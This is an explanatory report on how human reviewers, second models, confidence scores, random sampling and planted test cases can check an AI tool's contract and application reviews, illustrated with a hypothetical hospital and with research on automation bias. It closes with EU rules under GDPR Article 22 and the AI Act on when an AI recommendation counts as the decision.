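The officer can err by accepting the AI's bad advice or by rejecting its good advice, and it is hard to reduce one error without increasing the other. For example, a warning that the AI makes mistakes may lead the officer to catch more of them, but also to reject more good advice.

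### When a human check adds errors

Both errors count toward the final result:

final error = (share of recommendations that are wrong × rate at which people accept those) + (share that are right × rate at which people override those)

Suppose the hospital's tool is wrong about 10% of contracts. The officer accepts 70% of the wrong recommendations and overrides 5% of the right ones.

final error = (0.10 × 0.70) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.07 + 0.045 = 11.5%

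The tool alone would have been wrong only 10% of the time. In every 100 contracts, the officer corrects three of its mistakes but introduces four or five new ones by overriding 5% of its right recommendations. The new mistakes outnumber the corrections because the tool is right nine times as often as it is wrong.

This officer could override at most about one in 30 correct recommendations and still break even. Improving on the tool's decisions gets harder as the tool becomes more accurate. If it were wrong only 2% of the time, and the officer still caught 30% of its mistakes, the limit would be about one in 160.

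The formula assumes that when someone overrides a wrong recommendation, they replace it with the right outcome. This is always true if there are only two outcomes. But the hospital has three, and an officer who rightly rejects "approve" might refuse a contract that the hospital should have renegotiated. The final error would then be higher than the formula gives. The formula also counts all errors equally, although exposing patients' records is much worse than delaying a linen delivery by a week.

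### Caseworkers, teachers and managers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error among 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's complicated eligibility rules, and 94 of them saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

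| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers, but those with a nearly perfect one still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. They could have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

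Wrong suggestions also made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a chatbot, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, which means many caseworkers got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own.

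Based on these figures, caseworkers would get about 32.5% of answers wrong if they used a chatbot that was wrong on 10% of such questions. Roughly 8 points of that would come from following wrong suggestions and 24 from rejecting right ones. Their error rate would still be far below the 62% they had without help, but far above the chatbot's 10%.

The balance could differ in real casework. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, and caseworkers who could check the policy manual might catch more of the wrong suggestions and reject fewer of the right ones. The questions were also harder than most that caseworkers handle day to day.

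In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, and told them it came from either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if they thought the score came from AI than if they thought it came from a person. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. If the same is true of benefit claims, automation bias will do the most harm to people whose claims the AI wrongly rejects.

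People screening job applications can be even more likely to follow AI recommendations. In University of Washington research, they followed biased recommendations about 90% of the time, according to Norton (2026) in *Recruiters Follow AI’s Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

The preliminary paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary document review. The researchers gave 813 human-resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, either job descriptions or budgets. The managers found errors with an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of only about 0.48. They had to review and sign off on work that somebody else had apparently finished, much like physicians with AI-drafted replies to patients, though they were not judging a recommendation.

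Some managers read that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. Across the whole sample, the label had no significant effect. Fortune (2026) reported that managers found fewer errors in the AI employee's work, but that was true only of managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts, about a quarter of those surveyed. In that group, the F1 score was 7 points lower for the AI employee than for the AI tool, and managers assigned themselves 9 points less of the responsibility for the documents. This result is plausible but needs repeating, because the smaller group was also split among three versions of the experiment.

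### What the earlier research found

Research from before language models suggests that recommending an action is riskier than other kinds of help. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared higher and lower degrees of automation. More automation generally improved results while the machine worked, but people did worse when it failed and they had to take over. The trade-off was sharpest when a system went from helping people analyze information to helping them choose an action. In document review, this corresponds to going from comparison to recommendation.

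Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex real work. The evidence is also limited because only six of the 18 experiments covered both analysis and action, and most participants across the 18 were students. The main measure of failure was how well people coped when the automation broke down, whereas a contracts tool that fails will usually keep producing confident-sounding recommendations.

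In a later meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined when people and AI together do better than either alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

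| Comparison | Difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the stronger of the two did better still by itself. The result varied between tasks. In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI also scored 73% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

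The losses were in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do in most decisions about documents. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, as a hospital would by automating extraction and leaving the decision to an officer. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

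Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the pessimistic reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included experiments in which people learned whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

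Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both, they tended to do better (+0.30), although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. None of the experiments deliberately compared feedback with no feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

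This is awkward for contract review, where feedback is slow or never comes. If the officer approves a contract without a data-protection clause, nothing may go wrong for years, and the officer will conclude that approving it was fine. The hospital would have to provide the feedback itself, for example by having a senior lawyer review some finished cases with the officer each month.

### An AI system that got steadily worse

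The experiments so far mostly kept the AI's accuracy constant for each participant. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people would notice if it declined. The 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

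Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At the start, they did worse than the AI they were supervising because they overrode some of its correct answers. At the end, when every recommendation was wrong, they accepted about 42% of them. Only 12.5% mentioned afterward that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

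Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. The accuracy of their first answers did not decline significantly over the experiment. But in the last block their final answers were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Seeing the AI's answer had led them to abandon correct judgments. Their confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they had read that the AI was 96% accurate.

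Reviewing contracts differs from judging heart sounds. If a tool reports that a contract has a data-protection clause, the officer can ask to see the clause, whereas a participant who doubted the AI could only listen again. A contracts tool is also unlikely to go from mostly right to always wrong within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so it is hard to tell what caused the result. The experiment is better evidence that people can fail to notice a decline in an AI's accuracy than of how often contracts officers would.

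### Testing the remedies

**Judging before seeing the AI's view** is the best-known remedy, but Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit from it. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which similar techniques reduced overreliance, so the method may work in some settings. The weakness may be that people can revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments often gives better results than using either alone. The hospital could therefore record the officer's first answer, compare it with the tool's, and send any disagreement to someone else. The officer would then have to review every contract without the tool's recommendation, losing much of the time the tool saves.

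**Showing the evidence without a recommendation** has some indirect support. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists did not perform better on average when shown AI predictions, but did when given background information that the AI lacked. Under this approach, the hospital would give the officer the three findings about the contract, with links to the text, and a note of what the supplier does and whether it has already rejected the clause. The officer would then have to propose an outcome.

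Showing the AI's reasons along with its recommendation can make the advice more persuasive without making decisions more accurate. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports this from an experiment in which 228 evaluators judged proposals for an innovation contest with no AI help, with a bare recommendation to pass or reject, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) identifies a related danger, that people stop using what only they know. For example, a contracts officer who knows that a supplier is about to lose its data-protection manager might disregard this after reading the AI's well-organized case for approval.

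However, withholding the recommendation can also withhold useful help. The caseworkers in Los Angeles gained 27 points from a very accurate chatbot, and they would have gained less if they had seen only extracts from the rules. Withholding the recommendation makes most sense where the officer is at least as good at the decision as the tool, or has important information that the tool doesn't.

The case for **requiring written reasons** rests on older psychology research. Wiles and colleagues cite work by Lerner and Tetlock showing that people examine material more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgment. But neither Wiles and colleagues nor Gosciak and colleagues tested a requirement to give reasons, so we can only guess how it would affect decisions made with AI.

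Asking for a reason only when the officer overrides the tool could easily make things worse. If overriding takes a paragraph and agreeing takes a click, the officer would override fewer right recommendations but also accept more wrong ones. People do respond to such deterrents. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for another review when it was free, but only 45% did when an unnecessary request would cost them money. The hospital should ask for a reason either way, and the reason should cite something in the contract so that the officer can't simply paste in the tool's own explanation.

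There is little evidence for any particular **caseload limit**, although limiting caseload seems like common sense. Caseworkers spent less time on each question as they worked through the 45, but the accuracy of those with a chatbot rose slightly. The managers had about four minutes per document if they wanted to finish all five, and they missed many errors. No manager had more time, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have helped.

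Extra time helps only if people use it to open the documents. Caseworkers with a chatbot took a median of 37 seconds per question, almost the same as those without one, and still could not tell good suggestions from bad. But a limit on reviewers' workload may be necessary even if it is not sufficient. The Veterans Affairs officials who had to review over a thousand contract actions in a day needed more time.

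### What an override rate shows

An override rate is the share of recommendations that people reject. On its own, it doesn't show that a tool is good or that staff are really involved in decisions, which some laws require. But it is easy to calculate, and organizations may want to use it as evidence of either.

Here are three imaginary hospitals, each with 1,000 contracts and an override rate of 2%:

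| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful officer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Poor tool, inattentive officer | 200 | 15 | 5 | 190 |
| Good tool, officer who overrides the wrong cases | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Each of the three officers overrode 20 recommendations. In the first hospital, the low override rate was appropriate because there was little to correct. In the second, the officer let 185 bad recommendations through. In the third, the officer doubled the number of errors.

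A higher override rate is no more reassuring. The caseworkers in Los Angeles said they followed the chatbot about 70% of the time, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots. There was also almost no correlation (0.04) between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy. A 30% override rate would therefore have been evidence of the caseworkers' habits but not of the chatbot's accuracy.

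Judges' overrides of algorithmic advice can vary in quality. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges in one experiment followed a tool's risk recommendations 70% of the time. A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm, possibly because they picked out the relevant facts from information it did not use, which is the reason for having a judge. But Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's race, age and employment all helped predict when judges would depart from the advice, which may be a reason to worry about their overrides.

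To tell them apart, an organization needs some cases where it knows the right outcome. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests planting known errors among the real cases and measuring how often reviewers catch them. If the hospital planted 20 wrong recommendations and the officer overrode six, that would suggest the officer accepts roughly 70% of wrong recommendations, though with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Planted errors don't measure how often the officer rejects good advice, so the hospital would also need a second lawyer to review a sample of the officer's overrides without knowing which outcome the tool had proposed.

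## Placing checks between the steps

Suppose the hospital's AI tool extracts 20 facts from each supplier contract and gets each fact right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of contracts with all 20 facts right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18 in every 100 contracts would therefore have at least one wrong fact. At 95% accuracy per fact, about 64 in every 100 would.

Real errors tend to cluster, because one bad scan can spoil ten facts in the same contract. Clustering raises the share of contracts that are fully correct, to at most 99%. That share is lowest, at 80%, when no contract has more than one error, so 82% is close to the worst case.

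Mistakes in one step also cause mistakes in the next. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test for AI reviewers, reports this effect in the multi-step process used to build it. In one part of that process, a later step had an error rate of 31.4% when the earlier output was clean and 47.5% when it was flawed. But flawed input was uncommon and accounted for only about 16% of the later errors, so the hospital can't rely on a check after extraction to protect the comparison and the recommendation.

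### Why early errors become harder to see

When the tool records the outdated $500,000 cap, anyone with the amendment can see the mistake. After the comparison step, the file shows "liability cap: fails", and after the recommendation step, it shows "ask the supplier to accept more liability". That recommendation follows logically from a failed cap, and a checker who sees only the recommendation has no figure to compare with the amendment.

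Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this effect in a chain of four AI agents. One agent extracted figures from company filings, the next calculated changes and ratios, another wrote a report, and the last reviewed the report for consistency. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures immediately after extraction, then asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims in each agent's output without showing it the filings.

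| Output that GPT-4o examined | Altered figures it detected |
|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% |
| Calculations | 60.4% |
| Written report | 53.2% |
| Report after review | 50.9% |

They also compared placing an automatic check at different points. With no check, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check after each of the first three agents. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking early, because nothing in the design could correct an error that the final check detected. The check also matched figures against reference values, which the hospital won't have for a new contract.

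The check right after extraction caught 75.4% of the errors, almost as many as all three checks together (76.9%). But in about a third of the cases where a check caught a wrong figure, the report left the figure out instead of giving the correct one. The hospital should make sure that a correction replaces the value in the record and doesn't just add a comment to it.

A later checker can still catch an early error if given the source. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers looked for defects planted in software designs. Some defects were visible in the design document, and others conflicted with an earlier conversation that the reviewers never saw. Together, four reviews of each document missed only 10 of the 141 visible defects but missed 138 of the 141 conflicts with the conversation. One of the four, a five-stage review,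 took about five times as long as a single directed review and found no more defects, because none of its stages had the conversation either.

Whoever checks the hospital's recommendation therefore needs the contract, the amendment and the rule. For outdated clauses, a simple lookup in a register of the clauses in force may be enough. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a test in which AI reviewers with such a register were no better at catching faulty answers than a plain lookup in it, even when half of the register's links were missing. A lookup can detect only outdated clauses, but it would have caught the $500,000 cap.

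### Having a person verify everything

The hospital has at least four ways to check the tool's work, and the most obvious is to have a person verify every fact. For 1,000 contracts with 20 facts each, checking all 20,000 facts at ten seconds per fact would take about 56 hours. If the tool is 99% accurate, 200 of the facts are wrong. If the person corrects 70% of those and introduces no new errors, 60 remain, and the share of fully correct contracts rises from 82% to about 94%.

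This kind of check works best on recorded values that link to their source, and less well on blanks and rare errors. The person checking can also add errors by changing correct values, as the final-error formula showed.

Reading every document doesn't guarantee finding all the relevant ones in litigation either. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack in which human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which makes aiR, but the figure comes from critics of the claims made for aiR. Ahmadia and colleagues say that a senior reviewer commonly rereads 5% to 15% of each person's work.

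### Sending only doubtful items to a person

Having people check only the values that are likely to be wrong takes less time than having them check every value. To do this, the hospital needs a confidence score for each value and a threshold above which nobody checks the value.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that about 90% of the values with a score of 90% are right. But a tool that is right 74% of the time and gives every value a score of 74% is perfectly calibrated, and its scores don't help reviewers choose what to check. For that, right values also need to score higher than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every right value scores higher than every wrong one.

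A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, had two models extract values from invoices and advertising orders and state their confidence in each. The AUROC of the stated confidence was between 0.55 and 0.74. One model gave 99.5% confidence for a document's issue date but had copied the print date from the footer.

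Jin and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC built a better score from several clues, including how legible the text is, whether the value is where similar documents usually have it, whether the amounts add up, and whether a second model gives the same answer. AUROC rose above 0.9. The table shows what share of values could skip human review if at most 10% or 5% of the accepted values may be wrong.

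| Documents | Stated confidence, 10% limit | Combined score, 10% limit | Combined score, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.1% to 1.6% | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1% to 7.0% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| Advertising orders | 0.1% to 2.9% | 70.8% | 41.3% |

The combined score is a large improvement, but even the 5% limit is too loose for the hospital. If the hospital accepted all 20 facts in a contract at that error rate, only about 36% of contracts would be fully correct. The models in the test were also right on only 52% to 64% of the values. A more accurate model would leave fewer errors to catch, so the hospital could set a stricter limit and still accept a useful share of the values.

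*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports an even better result for GPT-4o on invoices, with 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of values with the highest scores. That figure can't be right, because about 27% of all the values were wrong. Even if all of the 20% sent to people were wrong, errors equal to about 7% of the total would remain among the accepted values, limiting accuracy on those to about 92%. The 99.1% may describe a smaller group, since Kumar elsewhere attributes it to the "top confidence band".

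Kumar's comparison of clues for choosing what to check is more useful. Asking the model the same question five times barely improved the choice, since a model can repeat the same mistake. Having it read the document differently, by listing whatever values it could find, helped more. The scan's legibility was a slightly better guide than the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Kumar's confidence score was also too high for free text, which is a concern for contracts because most clauses are free text.

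A score that works on one kind of document may fail on another. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) develops separate scores for whether a value is right and whether the system found the right place on the page. The AUROC for values was 0.94 on familiar kinds of document but fell to 0.61 and 0.78 on two unfamiliar kinds of form. The AUROC for location also fell, to 0.641 on one form and 0.675 on the other, but labeling about 120 fields from the new forms raised these figures to 0.905 and 0.829.

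The hospital should therefore test the scores on its own contracts, and again when it starts receiving a new type of contract. A default threshold means little before that test. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes an insurance prototype with a default of 0.7, but recommends regular audits against samples that experts have extracted. Harikrishnan and colleagues also warn against relying on AUROC alone. One of their settings had an AUROC of 0.98 but accepted only 1% of the fields.

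Confidence scores can also miss blanks. Jin and colleagues told their models to leave out any field that was absent from the page, so a field that a model overlooked never received a score. If the hospital used the same method, nobody would get an alert about the missing data-protection clause. The hospital should send every blank for a required item to a person, whatever the scores are.

### Having a second model review the first

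A second model can compare every record with its source, which would take people too long. But it adds little if both models make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model finds different errors.

Song ran 900 review sessions on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. In some sessions, Claude reviewed its own work, either in the original conversation or in a new one. In others, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or one of two Google Gemini models reviewed it.

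One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, found 64 (42.7%). Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been unrelated, so some errors were hard for both.

This is reasonable evidence for using two models, but it has several weaknesses:

- **The benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.** Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82 of the same 145, a difference that could be due to chance. The weakest Gemini model was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.
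- **The headline figures are the highest of several.** With other combinations of the same sessions, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.
- **A program decided which errors each review had found.** It relied partly on matching words with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Nobody checked its matches by hand.
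- **Some of the records are uncertain.** Song had no original output for the sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work, and excluded one set of them because of doubts about where it came from.

Using a different model didn't help much with omissions either. GPT-5.4 caught 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions, and Claude in a new session caught 48% and 19%. To catch the missing clause, the hospital would do better to have a model look for each required item separately, as Fox and colleagues did with clinical notes.

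A second model may be more useful for deciding which records people don't need to read. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) used one model to extract experiments on plastic recycling from research papers and another to compare each record with the paper. For papers with a hand-made answer key, an ordinary program also compared the records with the key. The researchers checked 49 randomly chosen records that both the second model and the program had accepted, and all 49 were correct.

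That result is encouraging, but if 6% of such records were wrong, a sample of 49 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. The program also needed an answer key, which the hospital won't have for new contracts. The second model alone agreed with people on 96 of 112 records (85.7%). That sample included every record on which the two graders disagreed, so it was harder than average. The researchers point out that the second model can't find experiments that the first never extracted.

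When the two models disagree, the hospital can send the record to a person. It can also use a score from the second model to decide which records to send. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes using such scores to choose which answers about contracts need human review. But people should not accept the second model's corrections automatically. Of 120 corrections that bin Javaid and colleagues reviewed, 59 fixed real errors, 57 replaced one acceptable entry with another, and four were wrong.

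### Having a person inspect a random sample

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 contracts and 100 of them breach its rule. The AI flags 90 of these and 45 that comply.

| | Breach the rule | Comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is 90% and precision is 67%. People who read the 135 flagged contracts can clear the 45 compliant ones, but they can't find the 10 breaches in the unflagged contracts. Elusion, the share of unflagged contracts that should have been flagged, is 10 in 865, or about 1.2%.

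The hospital doesn't know there are 10, so it has to estimate the number from a random sample of the unflagged contracts. A sample of 300 would contain three or four breaches on average. If it contained three, the hospital would estimate that 1% of the unflagged contracts, or about nine, breach the rule. With so few breaches in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from three to a little over 20.

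If the sample contains no breaches, the hospital can calculate an upper limit. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 compliant contracts in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, or roughly nine missed contracts. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after a clean sample of *n* documents. A clean sample of 60 would give a limit of 5%, or about 43 contracts.

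The shortcut sets the limit slightly too high here because the hospital has read more than a third of the unflagged contracts. Allowing for that lowers the limit to about seven. The true number in this example is 10, so the chance of a clean sample is about 1.4%.

Low elusion does not imply high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. The review marks 8,500 as relevant, and a sample of 1,500 from the rest contains 10 relevant ones. Elusion is only 0.67%, but that represents about 3,290 missed documents, so recall is about 67%. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 41% to 83%.

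Another recommendation is that the person reading the sample should not know how the AI classified each contract. The hospital could mix flagged and unflagged contracts so the reader doesn't assume they all comply. After recording a judgment, the reader can look at the AI's answer and reconsider, as long as the hospital logs every change.

A random sample can reveal errors that no score or second model picked up, including clauses that everyone overlooked. But it corrects only the errors it contains, here three or four of the 10. If the sample contains a breach, the hospital should find out why the AI missed it and search for similar contracts. The sample also has to include contracts that never reached the AI, since samples of the AI's output can't reveal them, as in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*.

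### Planting test cases

The sampling calculations assume that the reader notices every breach. If the reader catches only 70% of them, reading 300 contracts provides about as much evidence as reading 210 perfectly. The upper limit after a clean sample then rises from 1% to about 1.4%, or 12 contracts. The hospital can't learn the reader's catch rate from the sample, because a clean result could mean either that there were no breaches to find or that the reader missed them.

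It can measure the catch rate by planting known errors, as Neely suggests. Suppose it deletes the data-protection clause from copies of 40 compliant contracts and mixes the copies with the real contracts before extraction. The AI flags 36 of the copies, and the contracts assistant who reads the flagged contracts correctly rejects 27 of those. The AI caught 90% of the planted breaches, the assistant caught 75% of those the AI flagged, and the whole process caught 68%. Testing the AI alone would have measured only the 90% rate.

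With only 36 cases, the assistant's true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 86%. The four planted contracts that the AI missed can test the random sample, but the hospital should add more planted contracts directly to the sample to test its reader properly. It should also include contracts that a senior lawyer has already approved, to measure how often people reject compliant ones.

Errors planted to test a checker have to be as hard to notice as real ones, or the checker will look better than they are. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, models caught 71% to 98% of altered percentages, many of which were obviously implausible, but only 49% to 86% of altered dollar amounts.

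Deleting something cleanly is hard. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most failures, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. The hospital would have to search the schedules and amendments for a second data-protection clause and fix any numbering that would reveal the deletion.

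If the hospital plants a breach in one contract in three, the assistant will probably start expecting them and read more carefully than usual. Planting a few each week over several months would give a better picture of its ordinary work. The hospital also needs a list of the planted contracts that the assistant can't see, so that someone can remove them before anyone asks a supplier to restore a clause it never deleted.

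## Legal rules on who must decide

Few laws specify who must approve a contract between two organizations. A hospital, for example, can let an AI tool recommend a linen contract and set its own policy on who signs it. The rules are stricter for documents about a person, such as job applications and health insurance claims.

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union and also uses its tool on applications for nursing jobs. The tool extracts each applicant's qualifications, compares them with the requirements and recommends whom to interview.

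### When an output counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

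The article has three exceptions. A fully automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether a company can avoid Article 22 by having someone else make the final decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its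 customers made the decisions.

The Court disagreed. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for the effect on OQ, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. The legal decision can therefore come earlier in a process than the step the organization calls the decision.

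The Court also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judgment still allows credit scoring, but scoring that plays this role needs to fit one of the three exceptions.

### A recommendation that staff nearly always follow

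Recruiters at the hospital choose whom to interview, but they follow almost every recommendation. There is a good argument that the recommendation is then the decision, since "do not interview" leads to rejection as reliably as a low score led to refusal. EU data-protection regulators took a similar view in their 2018 guidelines, under which an employee who routinely applies an automated profile without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

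The hospital could reply that the SCHUFA case involved two organizations, whereas the hospital runs both the tool and the interviews. It can therefore explain the recommendation, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. It could also say that its recruiters agree with the tool because the tool is usually right. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the scores. A court considering the hospital's case would need similar evidence of how strongly its recruiters draw on the tool.

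An overall override rate can hide how rarely recruiters override rejections. Suppose the tool recommends interviewing 300 of 1,000 applicants and rejecting the other 700. If the recruiters override 47 interview recommendations and three rejection recommendations, their overall override rate is 5%, but they follow 99.6% of the rejection recommendations. The hospital should therefore calculate a separate rate for rejections and find out whether the recruiters read the applications before agreeing.

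If recruiters open only the 300 recommended applications, the question of human involvement is much easier, because no person has looked at the other 700. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn could let software discard emails that no one had read, but a rejected applicant has rights under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group, criticizes the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, again words the article as a right, but it would let an organization use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own around February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The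 current article applies until the two agree.

### Steps that the AI Act treats as minor

The GDPR regulates what organizations do with personal data, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves. An annex to the Act lists uses that are normally "high-risk", including recruitment, credit assessment, public benefits and asylum. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption is for systems intended to do one of four things:

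- **A narrow procedural task.** The Act's preamble mentions turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications.
- **Improving work that a person has already finished**, for example by polishing the language of a document.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A school could check whether a teacher's grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern. The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
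- **A preparatory task for an assessment**, such as indexing, searching or translating the files.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work, economic situation or reliability. The company that supplies a listed system judges whether it is exempt from the high-risk classification, but must document that assessment before putting the system on the market.

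A program that only copies license numbers and employment dates from nurses' applications into a table would probably be exempt. Comparison is harder to classify, because checking a license number against a public register looks like a narrow procedural task, but judging whether someone's experience suits a particular ward evaluates the person. A system that recommends whom to interview also evaluates people, so it is high-risk. If the hospital buys one product that does all of this, it can't treat the product as exempt just because copying the data would probably be exempt on its own.

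The exemption is weak because a modest task can still determine the outcome. If the extraction program overlooks a license on the third page of an application, the comparison will show the nurse as unqualified. A regulator could say the program materially influenced the outcome, while its supplier could say it only turned text into a table. Summaries like those in the British asylum pilot would raise the same problem in an EU country.

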